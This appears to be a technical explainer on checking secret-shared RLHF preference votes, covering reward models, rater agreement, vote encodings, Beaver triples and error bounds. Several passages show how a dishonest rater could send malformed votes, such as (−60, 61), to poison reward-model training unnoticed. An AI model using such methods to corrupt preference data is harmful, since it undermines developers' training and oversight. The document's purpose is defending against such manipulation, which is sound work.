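# Checking Secret-Shared Preference Votes for RLHF: Rejecting Malformed Votes Without Seeing Them

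## Preference votes, reward models and secret shares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads a prompt with two or more candidate responses and picks the best one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices, fits a second model to predict them, and adjusts the language model until its responses score well with the second model. Staff at the developer, or at a firm it hires, can normally see what each rater chose.

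Cryptographers know how to add up votes without seeing any individual vote. Each rater splits a vote into random-looking pieces and sends each piece to a different server. Each server adds up the pieces it holds, and the servers' sums combine to reveal only the total. Because nobody can inspect the individual votes, a dishonest rater could submit one that counts as fifty. Methods for catching such votes come from private measurement, where a company might want to know how many people use an app feature without learning who does. Their use on RLHF votes is still only a proposal, and any claims about the combination are inferred from two separate literatures.

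### From a choice to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually make one from a language model by removing its last layer, so that each response comes out as a list of numerical features, and adding a new layer that weighs the features and sums them. Raters never supply the number itself. They supply choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in score into a probability of winning. In the form that Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

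$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters would choose A. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 2 gives about 88% for A.

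Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log P over all votes. In the example, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the sum and a vote for B adds 1.31. The gradient has size 0.73 for a vote for B, which lowers the score gap, and 0.27 for a vote for A, which raises it. A surprising vote therefore moves the model nearly three times as much as an expected one, which matters when some of the raters may be dishonest.

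The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model, rewarding high-scoring responses and penalizing changes that take the model too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, fits the same formula to the same choices without a separate reward model.

Many projects ask raters for more than a choice between two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose raters use a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a seventh option for "neither response is valid". The developer averages and rounds the scores for each pair, and doesn't train the reward model on pairs that come out at zero. Where raters judge responses one at a time, the developer can turn the judgements into comparisons afterwards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic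 Alignment* (2025) does this with one dataset, counting each rater's judgement as a vote for one response or the other.

In all these cases the rater picks one option from a short list. The pick can be represented by a vector with one entry per option, where the chosen option's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. This is called a unit vector in mathematics and a one-hot vector in programming. The vector has two entries for a choice between two responses and seven for the NVIDIA scale.

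### Who the raters are, and how far they agree

Most comparisons get very few votes. The HH dataset (2022) has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt, and the later PRISM dataset also has one rater per prompt. These figures come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which compares both datasets with its own, Community Alignment, collected at Meta. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries, who chose among four responses each time. At least ten people voted on 2,582 of its prompts.

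Some datasets collect several votes per item, but fewer than ten. NVIDIA required three to five raters for each of its samples. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four votes per comparison from a pool of 227 raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one in four of these votes at random in its experiment "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Two people who judge the same pair often disagree. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement between human raters approaching 80% on 300 text samples, and compares that with a range of 60 to 75%. For *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two raters both picked a side, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

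NVIDIA's weighted kappa of 0.890 looks much better, but it was calculated after Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the three votes in each sample that agreed most and discarded samples where those three were still more than two steps apart. Instructions also affect agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), telling expert raters to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors raised the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons from 0.63 to 0.75.

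People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. They kept 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The sample is small, and the task, judging how a model uses what it remembers about a person, is unusually personal. Still, honest votes against the majority are common, and casting one is not a sign of bad faith.

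A labelling firm usually stands between rater and developer. Scale AI and Translated supplied the more than 6,400 people, from 77 countries and regions, who worked on the NVIDIA data. Meta hired raters through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Specialists cost more. Surge AI recruited the experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* at $250 an hour. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) used Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Some teams are small and permanent, like the 29 degree-holding raters of *Cheems* (2025), who each make about 40 three-way comparisons a day. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies ordinary chatbot users as raters, who see two answers side by side and click on the one they like.

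### Why a rater might want a vote hidden

How much a vote reveals about the voter depends heavily on the question. The clearest example is Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and picked a favourite from four responses to each. The researchers had generated three of the four responses and selected them by hand to differ in values. On one kind of prompt, they coded a secular response as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, then averaged each person's picks to place that person between secular and traditional values. They wanted to describe populations, but the same calculation can place an individual using only a handful of picks on questions about ordinary chatbot use. Positions on this scale also correlate with common political divides.

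Ordinary comparisons probably disclose less. By default, language models write similar responses, and raters cannot show a preference for an answer they are not offered. In 60 to 80% of cases in the same study, none of a model's four responses was traditional, or none stressed security over self-expression. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested for individual tastes directly. They fitted a reward model with a part common to all raters and a correction for each rater, then deleted the corrections. On Community Alignment, accuracy on unseen pairs changed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, the corrections showed no reliable benefit either.

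When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so the method could detect at least some preferences. Their result makes it hard to claim that any set of votes characterizes the voter, but it does not rule out weaker patterns or patterns that their linear corrections cannot express. Votes that fail to predict a rater's next vote might also still reveal the rater's religion.

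Evidence from neighbouring fields leans the other way, though it is only an analogy. Earlier work cited in *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) inferred the gender of a recommender system's users from their ratings, with the help of a small group who had disclosed theirs. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual raters, warns that repeated labelling behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. A single vote is weak evidence because the rater might reverse it three days later, but noise averages out over many votes, and the median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons.

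Professional raters have a further reason to keep their votes private. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who judge a model's recommendations and whose choices could expose their strategies and appetite for risk. In such cases the question is usually not secret. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) treats prompts and responses as public and only the label as private, and notes that some raters might refuse to hand over their labels in readable form. Raters whose pay depends on a quality score may also vote as they expect others to vote, and might vote more freely if no one could see their votes, though this is a guess.

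People who want to read individual votes mostly have good reasons. NVIDIA's cleaning procedure requires every vote to be readable. *Cheems* assigns tasks partly by raters' past performance, *PrivacyAlign* deletes all the work of careless raters, and the method in *Users as Annotators* tracks each user's preferences over time. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges dataset makers to publish individual votes, preferably without names, because averaging erases minority views. Hiding votes would make all of this impossible or much harder. Raters' comments would have to be hidden too, because NVIDIA's raters justify each choice in one or two sentences, and anyone who could read those could infer the vote.

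### Splitting a vote between two servers

Additive secret sharing makes a vote unreadable but still countable. It works in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. For example, the integers from 0 to 16 form a finite field if addition and multiplication wrap around at 17, so that 12 + 9 gives 4. The wrap-around number must be prime so that division also works.

In a comparison with three options, A, B and tie, a vote for A is (1, 0, 0). The rater's device draws three random numbers between 0 and 16, say (5, 12, 9), and sends them to server 1. It then subtracts them from the vote, adding 17 to any negative result, and sends the outcome, (13, 5, 8), to server 2. These two vectors are the shares. They add up to (18, 17, 17), and subtracting 17 from each number gives back the vote, (1, 0, 0).

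Neither server learns anything about the vote from its own share. Server 1 holds (5, 12, 9), which fits a vote for A if the other share is (13, 5, 8), a vote for B if it is (12, 6, 8), and a tie if it is (12, 5, 9). All three are equally consistent with server 1's share, and no amount of computing power would help it choose between them, because the numbers in its share are random whatever the vote. The same holds for server 2.

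Two more raters now vote on the same comparison, one for B and one for A.

| | Vote (A, B, tie) | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 12, 9) | (13, 5, 8) |
| Rater 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (14, 3, 6) | (3, 15, 11) |
| Rater 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 16, 10) | (16, 1, 7) |
| Sum, wrapping at 17 | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 14, 8) | (15, 4, 9) |

Each server adds up its own column and sends only the totals to the developer. The developer adds the two sets of totals, (4, 14, 8) and (15, 4, 9), modulo 17 and gets (2, 1, 0), which means two votes for A, one for B and no ties. This works because the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Real systems use a far larger prime, because with 17 a unanimous vote by seventeen raters would be counted as zero.

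The total can still reveal a person's vote. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of a batch with one measurement in it is that measurement. RLHF comparisons often have only one rater each, so a developer who received a separate total for every comparison in HH or PRISM would receive the votes themselves. Secret sharing can hide individual votes from the developer only when several raters answer the same question or the servers add votes across questions. It does not by itself add noise to the totals, a further protection known as differential privacy.

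### Raters, servers and developer

Barnes and colleagues wrote their draft specification for the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises on cryptography for internet standards. The draft has three kinds of participant, called client, aggregator and collector. In RLHF, the client would be the rater, who splits the vote into shares. The aggregators would be the servers, which add up the shares. The collector would be the developer, who combines the servers' sums and trains the reward model on the result.

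Barnes and colleagues explain that raters and the developer both have to trust the servers. Raters have to trust that the servers will not all pool their shares, since anyone holding every share of a vote can read it. One honest server is normally enough to prevent this. The developer has to trust the servers to do the arithmetic properly. One organisation may play two roles, so a developer could run one of the servers itself and leave the other to an outside body. It is doubtful whether a labelling firm could be that outside body, because the developer is its customer.

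Nobody appears to have built a system that checks hidden preference votes. Searches in December 2026 for secret sharing, or multiparty computation more generally, applied to RLHF labels turned up none. The closest work is *SEDML* (2021), in which several organisations each hold a trained model, called a teacher. Every teacher labels the same public example, the organisations split the label vectors into shares, and cloud servers add the shares and release the winning label if there is enough consensus. This procedure is similar to the one in the table above, but the voters are models rather than people with opinions to protect.

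Rater 3 can cheat by sharing the vector (9, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). Server 1 receives (2, 16, 10), as before. Server 2 receives (7, 1, 7) instead of (16, 1, 7). Both vectors are random, so server 2 cannot tell the difference. The developer now computes a total of (10, 1, 0). Eleven votes from three raters would arouse suspicion, but the total does not show which rater cheated. In a large batch, a rater who shares (40, −39, 0) would not arouse suspicion at all, because the entries add up to 1 and the total number of votes is correct.

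Barnes and colleagues point out that shares of a valid measurement are, by design, indistinguishable from shares of an invalid one. The randomness that hides an honest rater's vote also hides a dishonest rater's, so no server can detect a bad vote from its own share alone. The servers have to exchange some information about their shares, and that information must not be enough to reconstruct the vote.

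## What counts as a well-formed vote

A vote is well-formed if its vector belongs to the allowed set, and malformed otherwise. The developer has to choose this set before the servers can test a hidden vote. Whether a vote is well-formed does not depend on the rater's opinion, identity or other votes. For a choice between A, B and a tie, the allowed set consists of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Sketching*, call such a set a language and define it for vectors of a fixed length over a fixed finite field.

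### What one unchecked vote can do

Most comparisons have only a few raters, but for *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people each judged the same 400 pairs of answers. Suppose 99 honest raters split 80 to 19 in favour of A on one such pair, and the hundredth submits (−1000, 1001). The totals become −920 for A and 1,020 for B. That one vote turns A's 61-vote lead into a loss, but the totals still add up to 100.

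A finite field has no negative numbers, so the client sends −1,000 as the prime minus 1,000, and the developer sees −920 only by reading very large totals as negative. Anyone who looked at this result would throw it out, but an automated training run might not. With a negative count for A, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap widens in B's favour, so training never settles on a gap.

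A more careful attacker would send (−60, 61). The totals are then 20 and 80, an ordinary result for 100 raters. The attacker only needs a rough idea of how the others will vote.

Wrecking the count takes even less skill. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai describe a "garbage" vote in *Function Secret Sharing* that adds a random amount to every entry, erasing all the counts collected before it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) make the same point about a single random number in *Prio*, a system for collecting private statistics. The developer cannot undo the damage without knowing the number. A bug in one rater's software could have the same effect.

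### Sincere, eligible and consistent votes

A check for well-formedness cannot detect an insincere vote. In *Prio*, dishonest participants can affect the result only by misreporting their own data. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars that report their speed. If the permitted range is 0 to 200 km/h, the servers can reject a report of 100,000, but they cannot tell whether a car reporting 120 is really doing 60. Similarly, a rater who prefers A can submit a well-formed vote for B, and that vote may still do harm.

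Eligibility is about who may vote and how often. The vote (50, 0) is malformed, but fifty separate votes of (1, 0) are all well-formed and add the same amount to the total. To stop them, the servers need a rule such as one vote per rater per comparison. Secret sharing hides the vote but not who cast it, so the servers can enforce the rule through ordinary user accounts. Barnes and colleagues leave this to whoever builds the application. Their draft standard requires servers to prove their identity to clients but not the reverse, and it suggests client authentication and rate limits as additional controls. It also recommends using the random number attached to each vote to detect resubmitted copies of old votes.

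A well-formed vote need not be consistent with the rater's other votes. A rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in three separate comparisons, and all three votes would be well-formed. Some raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their preference after three days, and each rater's two votes were still well-formed. Testing for consistency would require linking a rater's hidden votes to one another, and a strict test would exclude many honest raters.

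### Two options need only one bit

For a plain choice between A and B, the vote can be a single number b, with 0 for A and 1 for B. The allowed set is then {0, 1}, and b belongs to it exactly when

$$b^2 = b$$

This is the same as b(b − 1) = 0. In a finite field, a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so b must be 0 or 1. Wrap-around arithmetic does not always have this property. Modulo 6, 3 × 3 = 9 ≡ 3, so 3 would pass as a bit. The draft by Barnes and colleagues uses the same equation as its simplest check.

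The sum of the bits is the number of votes for B, and the remaining accepted votes are for A. A two-entry unit vector would carry the same information but need an extra rule to keep the entries consistent, so it is worth using only if raters may abstain.

With three options, a single number no longer works because different sets of votes can give the same total. If A is 0, a tie is 1 and B is 2, then two ties add up to 2, and so do one vote for A and one for B. Ties are too common to ignore, making up 26.32% of the votes in the MultiPref dataset after *ResponseRank* filtered out overlong texts. A unit vector is therefore the natural choice for three or more options. *MPC Validation and Aggregation of Unit Vectors* (Gray, Joy and Gerla, 2017) recommends it for any selection from a list.

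### The two rules for a unit vector

Every entry of a unit vector must be 0 or 1, and the entries must add up to 1. Either rule alone would accept malformed vectors. Of the 4,913 vectors with three entries modulo 17, 289 have entries that add up to 1 and 8 contain only zeros and ones, but only 3 meet both conditions.

The vote (1000, −999) satisfies the sum rule but breaks the entry rule, while (1, 1) satisfies the entry rule but breaks the sum rule. With two responses, (1, 1) leaves the margin unchanged and only moves the percentages towards 50. With three, (1, 1, 0) amounts to a vote against the third.

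A rater who is torn between A and B might want to give half a vote to each. Modulo 17, one half is 9, because 9 + 9 = 18 = 1. The half vote is therefore (9, 9, 0), which satisfies the sum rule but breaks the entry rule, since 9² = 81 = 13, not 9. Without the entry rule, one half vote would look like nine extra votes for each response, or about nine quintillion in a 64-bit field. Two half votes would add up to one ordinary vote for each response, so the total makes sense only if the number of half votes is even. A developer who wants to allow half votes can instead give every rater two points to put on one option or divide between two.

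Whether the zero vector is malformed depends on the voting rules. Boyle and colleagues treat it as an abstention, and several of their tests accept it along with the unit vectors unless the servers also check the sum of the entries. This check is easy to overlook. Gray and colleagues implemented three tests for unit vectors without it. By their formulas, two of the tests also accept the zero vector. With two servers, the third accepts a vector whose only non-zero entry is −1, which cancels someone else's vote.

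An abstention cannot distort the counts, but a rater paid per vote could earn money by submitting only zeros. The developer can count abstentions by subtracting the sum of all the totals from the number of accepted votes. When abstentions are allowed, it can no longer find A's count by subtracting B's from the number of accepted votes.

### Encodings for other questions

| Question | Allowed vectors | A looser rule | A vote it lets through |
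|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 and 1 | Any number | 1000 |
| A, B or tie | The 3 unit vectors | Entries add up to 1 | (1000, −999, 0) |
| A, B or tie, with abstention | The same 3 and (0, 0, 0) | Every entry is 0 or 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Five-point rating | The 5 unit vectors | Every entry is 0 or 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Like or dislike one of four, or abstain | At most one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1 | Every entry is −1, 0 or 1 | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
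| Approve up to two of four | Zeros and ones, with at most two ones | Whole numbers from 0 that add up to at most 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rank three responses, one bit per pair | The 6 combinations that form an order | Every bit is 0 or 1 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

**Ratings.** The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. If each vote is a unit vector with five entries, the sum of the votes shows how many raters chose each point. The client could instead send a single number, and the servers would check that it is between 0 and 4. This is shorter, but the developer would learn only the sum of the ratings, so 50 raters at each extreme would look the same as 100 in the middle.

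Range checks can also let through numbers that are too large. If the limit is 4, three bits with the usual binary weights of 1, 2 and 4 can also encode 5, 6 and 7. Barnes and colleagues use weights of 1, 2 and 1 instead, so the bits can never add up to more than 4. This gives some numbers two encodings. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both mean 3, and both are allowed and count the same.

The codes in a real dataset may not form a continuous range. In the NVIDIA data, Wang and colleagues use −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 for the six degrees of preference, and −100 for "neither response is valid". A check for numbers from −3 to 3 would wrongly accept 0, which isn't an option, and reject −100. Extending the range down to −100 would allow 104 values for seven options. The developer also shouldn't add up these codes, because one honest −100 would outweigh 33 votes of "much better". If each vote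 is a unit vector with seven entries, the developer gets a count for each option and can weight the counts afterwards.

Boneh and colleagues allow votes of 1, 0 and −1, meaning like, abstain and dislike. A comparison between two responses needs only one such number, with 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. The allowed values are the solutions of x³ = x. The total gives the margin but not the counts, so a margin of 30 among 100 raters could mean 65 votes to 35, or 30 to none with 70 ties. With more responses, the rules must also limit how many entries can be non-zero. Otherwise a rater could send (1, −1, −1, −1) and put the first response two votes ahead of each rival instead of one.

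**Several approvals.** Barnes and colleagues also specify a check for questions where raters may tick any number of options up to a limit, including none. If raters may tick up to two of four responses, 11 of the 16 vectors of zeros and ones are allowed. The method by Boneh and colleagues can require an exact number of ticks, which for two out of four leaves 6 vectors. It also allows split votes, where each rater has several votes and may give more than one to the same option, so (2, 0, 0, 0) is well-formed. In a draft by Thomson and Cook (2026), a vector passes if its values add up to less than a chosen limit. That suits split votes, but on its own it is too loose for approvals, because a rater could put every approval on one response.

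The encodings for full rankings are derived from the same building blocks and do not come from a published system. The most direct is a unit vector with one entry for each possible order. It needs 6 entries for three responses and 24 for four, but 3,628,800 for ten. For four or more responses, a grid of bits is smaller, with a row for each place and a column for each response. Every row and every column must contain exactly one 1. If the servers checked only the rows, a rater could put A in first, second and third place.

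The rater can also send one bit per pair. With three responses, let x be 1 if A beats B, y be 1 if B beats C, and z be 1 if A beats C. Two of the eight combinations go round in a circle. The other six are the possible rankings, and they are exactly the combinations of bits that satisfy

$$xy + z = xz + yz$$

With more than three responses, every group of three has to satisfy this equation. These checks are enough to rule out all circular preferences, because if each pair has a winner, any cycle contains a cycle of three. For four responses, they leave 24 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, one for each ranking. From the totals, the developer learns how many raters preferred each response to each of the others, which are the counts that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Under this encoding, the answers in a well-formed vote must be consistent with each other, but need not be consistent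 with those in other votes.

### When client and servers disagree about the question

A careless client might send a vector of the wrong length. The servers can usually detect this without cryptography, because a full share has as many entries as the vote. The format in the draft by Barnes and colleagues fixes the length. But with its check for lists of numbers, the servers may still accept a vote when they and the client disagree about how many numbers there are and how large each may be, if the encoded size is the same.

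Suppose a client encodes ratings of two responses from 0 to 7, while the servers expect ratings of three responses from 0 to 3. Both formats take six bits. The rater gives a 5 and a 2, which the client encodes as (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The servers divide the same six bits into (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0), and count a rating of 1 for each of three responses. Every entry is a valid bit, so the vote passes. The draft includes a context string that the client and servers must agree on. A developer could prevent this miscount by putting the question and its format in that string.

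Mistakes can also happen before the client encodes a vote. The interface in *Too Good to Be Real?* showed the two answers in random left–right order. A client that recorded "left" instead of "answer A" would reverse about half of the votes, and the reversed votes would still be well-formed.

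## Checking a hidden vote with random sums

Two servers that hold shares of a vote can do some arithmetic on it without talking to each other. If both multiply their shares by 3, they hold shares of three times the vote. If each adds up the entries of its share, the two results are shares of the sum of the vote's entries. Any weighted sum works the same way, as long as both servers know the weights. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because, if x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the product xy includes x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and neither server holds both factors of either term.

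To check that every entry v of a vote is 0 or 1, the servers could test whether v² = v, but this takes one hidden multiplication per entry. In *Function Secret Sharing*, Boyle and colleagues describe a check that needs only one multiplication for a vote of any length. The servers compress the hidden vote into two random weighted sums and test those. Cryptographers call such a short random summary a linear sketch.

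### The check step by step

Only after both servers have their shares of the vote (v₁, …, vₙ) do they draw a random number r_j for each entry. Both use the same numbers. In practice one server picks a short random key and sends it to the other, and both expand it into as many numbers as they need. From its own share, each server computes its share of two sums:

$$z_1 = \sum_j r_j v_j, \qquad z_2 = \sum_j r_j^2 v_j$$

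Together they then test whether z₁² = z₂.

An honest vote always passes. If its single 1 is in place k, every other term is 0, so z₁ is r_k and z₂ is r_k². An abstention also passes, because both sums are 0. To exclude abstentions, the servers can also send each other the sums of their own shares and check that the two sums add up to 1. The result of this second test doesn't depend on chance, and it reveals nothing about an honest vote because the total is always 1.

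Suppose the servers work modulo 101 and draw r = (17, 42, 88), whose squares are 87, 47 and 68. A vote for the second of three options, (0, 1, 0), gives z₁ = 42 and z₂ = 47. It passes because 42² = 1,764 = 17 × 101 + 47. The entries of the malformed vote (5, −4, 0) also add up to 1. This vote gives z₁ = 5 × 17 − 4 × 42 = −83, which is 18, and z₂ = 5 × 87 − 4 × 47 = 247, which is 45. It fails because 18² = 324, which is 21, not 45.

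The servers have to square z₁ while it is still hidden, rather than publish z₁ and z₂ and compare them. Both servers know the random numbers, so a server that saw z₁ = 42 would find 42 in second place on its list and learn the vote.

### One hidden multiplication

For this step the servers use a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Somebody prepares two random numbers a and b and their product c, splits all three into shares and gives each server its part. This set of numbers is a Beaver triple. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers publish d = x − a and e = y − b. Because a and b are random and hidden, d and e reveal nothing about x and y. The product is then

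$$xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c$$

Each server has d and e and its own shares of a, b and c, so it can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. Only one server adds the public term de, because it would be counted twice if both did.

In the vote check, x and y both equal z₁. The table shows each step of the procedure for the honest vote (0, 1, 0), modulo 101.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
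|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | (64, 9, 30) | (37, 93, 71) | (0, 1, 0) |
| z₁ | 66 | 77 | 42 |
| z₂ | 52 | 96 | 47 |
| a | 50 | 81 | 30 |
| b | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| c = ab | 90 | 39 | 28 |
| d = z₁ − a (published) | 16 | 97 | 12 |
| e = z₁ − b (published) | 46 | 22 | 68 |
| z₁² | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| z₁² − z₂ (published) | 50 | 51 | 0 |

Server 1 computes its share of z₁² as 12 × 68 + 12 × 20 + 68 × 50 + 90 = 4,546, which is 1 modulo 101. Server 2 computes its share as 12 × 55 + 68 × 81 + 39 = 6,207, which is 46 modulo 101. After subtracting their shares of z₂, they publish 50 and 51. These add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so they accept the vote. Each could have predicted the other's final number, so neither has learned anything except that the vote is well-formed.

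The formula for this in the conference version of the paper contains a mistake. It uses shares of x and y where it should use shares of a and b, and it has every server add de. Two servers that followed it as written would reject almost every honest vote.

When a vote fails, the published result is some other number, which may reveal a little about the entries. This matters when a software bug makes an honest rater's vote fail. In *Arithmetic Sketching*, Boneh and colleagues suggest that the servers multiply the result by a hidden random number before publishing it, so that it reveals only that the vote failed. This requires one more multiplication and slightly raises the chance of accepting a malformed vote.

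### A dishonest triple

Two servers could make the triple themselves, but this takes public-key cryptography and much more communication. Boyle and colleagues instead have the rater's device make the triple and send it with the vote. This seems risky because the servers are checking the rater.

A dishonest rater can lie only about the product of a and b, because any shares of a and b are valid shares of some pair of numbers. If the rater sends c = ab + χ instead of ab, the servers test whether z₁² − z₂ + χ is 0. An honest vote with a false triple always fails. A malformed vote passes only if χ cancels z₁² − z₂, and the rater has to choose χ before the servers draw their random numbers.

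For (5, −4, 0) in the example, the gap is 21 − 45 = −24, so χ would have to be 24 for the vote to pass. If the first two random numbers had been 3 and 10, the gap would have been −30 and χ would have had to be 30. For this vote, the gap always equals 20(r₁ − r₂)². With an honest triple, the vote passes only if r₁ = r₂, which has a 1 in 101 chance. With χ = 24, it passes only if r₁ − r₂ is 25 or −25, which has a 2 in 101 chance. A false triple can therefore at most double this rater's chance of passing the check.

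### Proof of the error bound

The same limit holds for every malformed vote. Let p be the number of elements in the field, an odd prime. Multiplying out the square gives

$$z_1^2 - z_2 + \chi = \sum_j (v_j^2 - v_j)\, r_j^2 + \sum_{j<k} 2 v_j v_k\, r_j r_k + \chi$$

If the vote is a unit vector or the zero vector, all the coefficients of the random numbers are 0. Any other vote has an entry other than 0 or 1, or at least two entries equal to 1.

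Suppose first that some entry v_j is neither 0 nor 1. If we fix all the random numbers except r_j, the remaining expression is a quadratic in r_j whose leading coefficient, v_j² − v_j, is not 0. A quadratic has at most two roots in a field, so at most two of the p possible values of r_j let the vote pass.

Now suppose that every entry is 0 or 1 and at least two are 1. The squared terms disappear. Pick a place j that holds a 1, and let S be the sum of the random numbers in the other places that hold a 1. The expression is then 2S·r_j plus terms that don't contain r_j. The chance that S is 0 is 1/p. If S is not 0, exactly one value of r_j lets the vote pass, and the chance of drawing it is also 1/p.

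In both cases, a malformed vote passes with probability at most 2/p. Boyle and colleagues get this bound from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, by which a non-zero polynomial of degree d, in any number of variables, is zero on at most a fraction d/p of all points. The proof requires p to be odd because 2v_jv_k would vanish modulo 2. For other fields, they offer a variant with two independent lists of random numbers, r_j and s_j, and a third sum weighted by the products r_js_j. The servers then test whether z₁z₂ = z₃. *Trinqet* (2026), a protocol for counting triangles in graphs split among several parties, still uses this product test. It adds a fourth sum, with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, that gives the position of the 1.

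Modulo 101, the bound is about 2%, far too high for real use. With a 64-bit prime it is about one in nine quintillion, so an attacker who submitted a million malformed votes would have less than one chance in nine trillion of getting one accepted.

The check works only if raters don't know the random numbers when they write their votes. A rater who knew that r was (17, 42, 88) could send the malformed vote (13, 37, −49). It would pass both tests because its entries add up to 1, z₁ is 89, z₂ is 43, and 89² is 43 modulo 101. For these random numbers, 101 vectors pass both tests, and only three of them are unit vectors. The servers can use one key for many votes, as Boyle and colleagues point out, provided the votes don't depend on it. If a server leaked the key to a rater, that rater could send malformed votes that pass.

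### Like, dislike, abstain and other votes

Boneh and colleagues generalized this check into a method called arithmetic sketching. A sketching scheme consists of a random matrix, which compresses the vote into a few sums, and a small set of equations that the sums must satisfy. The equations can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and they must not grow with the length of the vote or the size of the field. A well-formed vote must always pass, and a malformed one may pass only with a small probability.

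The construction can be described geometrically. In the original check, each option gets a random point (r, r²) on the parabola y = x². An honest vote selects one of these points, and the servers confirm that it lies on the curve. A malformed vote scales a point or combines several, which almost always gives a point off the curve. Using a different curve changes which votes the servers accept.

To require an exact unit vector, the servers use the curve y = (x + 1)². The weights are r_j and (r_j + 1)², and the servers test whether (z₁ + 1)² = z₂. The curve does not pass through the origin, so an abstention fails without a separate sum test. With the example's numbers, the new second weights are 21, 31 and 43. The vote (0, 1, 0) gives z₁ = 42 and z₂ = 31, and it passes because 43² equals 31 modulo 101.

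For like, dislike and abstain, the curve is y = x³. It passes through the origin, and if it contains a point (x, y) it also contains (−x, −y), so the servers accept 0 and −1 as well as 1. The weights are r_j and r_j³. A dislike of the third option, (0, 0, −1), gives z₁ = 13 and z₂ = 76, and it passes because 13³ is 76. A rater who tries to like the first option and dislike the second gets z₁ = 76 and z₂ = 10, but 76³ is 30, so this vote fails. Boneh and colleagues state the result for every field of odd characteristic, but it does not hold in characteristic 3, which is too small a prime for any real system to use. There, the cube of a sum equals the sum of the cubes, so (1, 1, 0) passes.

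Raters who can divide several points among the options need more sums. Think of the vote as a bag that contains the random number r_j as many times as option j has points. If the bag holds at most two numbers, multiplying three different items from it and adding up all such products gives 0, because there is no third item. Newton's identities express this quantity in terms of sums that the servers can compute. With z₃ as the sum of the r_j³v_j, the test for two points is

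$$z_1^3 - 3z_1z_2 + 2z_3 = 0$$

For the vote (2, 0, 0), the sums are 34, 73 and 29, and the left-hand side is 15 − 73 + 58 = 0. For the vote (3, 0, 0), the left-hand side is 87, so the vote fails. For one point, the same reasoning gives the original test, z₁² = z₂.

For these tests in *Arithmetic Sketching*, more sums require more computation by each server, a higher degree generally requires more rounds of messages, and more hidden multiplications require the servers to exchange more data.

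| Allowed votes | Sums | Degree | Hidden multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit vector or an abstention | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly a unit vector | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Like or dislike one option, or abstain | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Any number in one place, zeros elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 2 |
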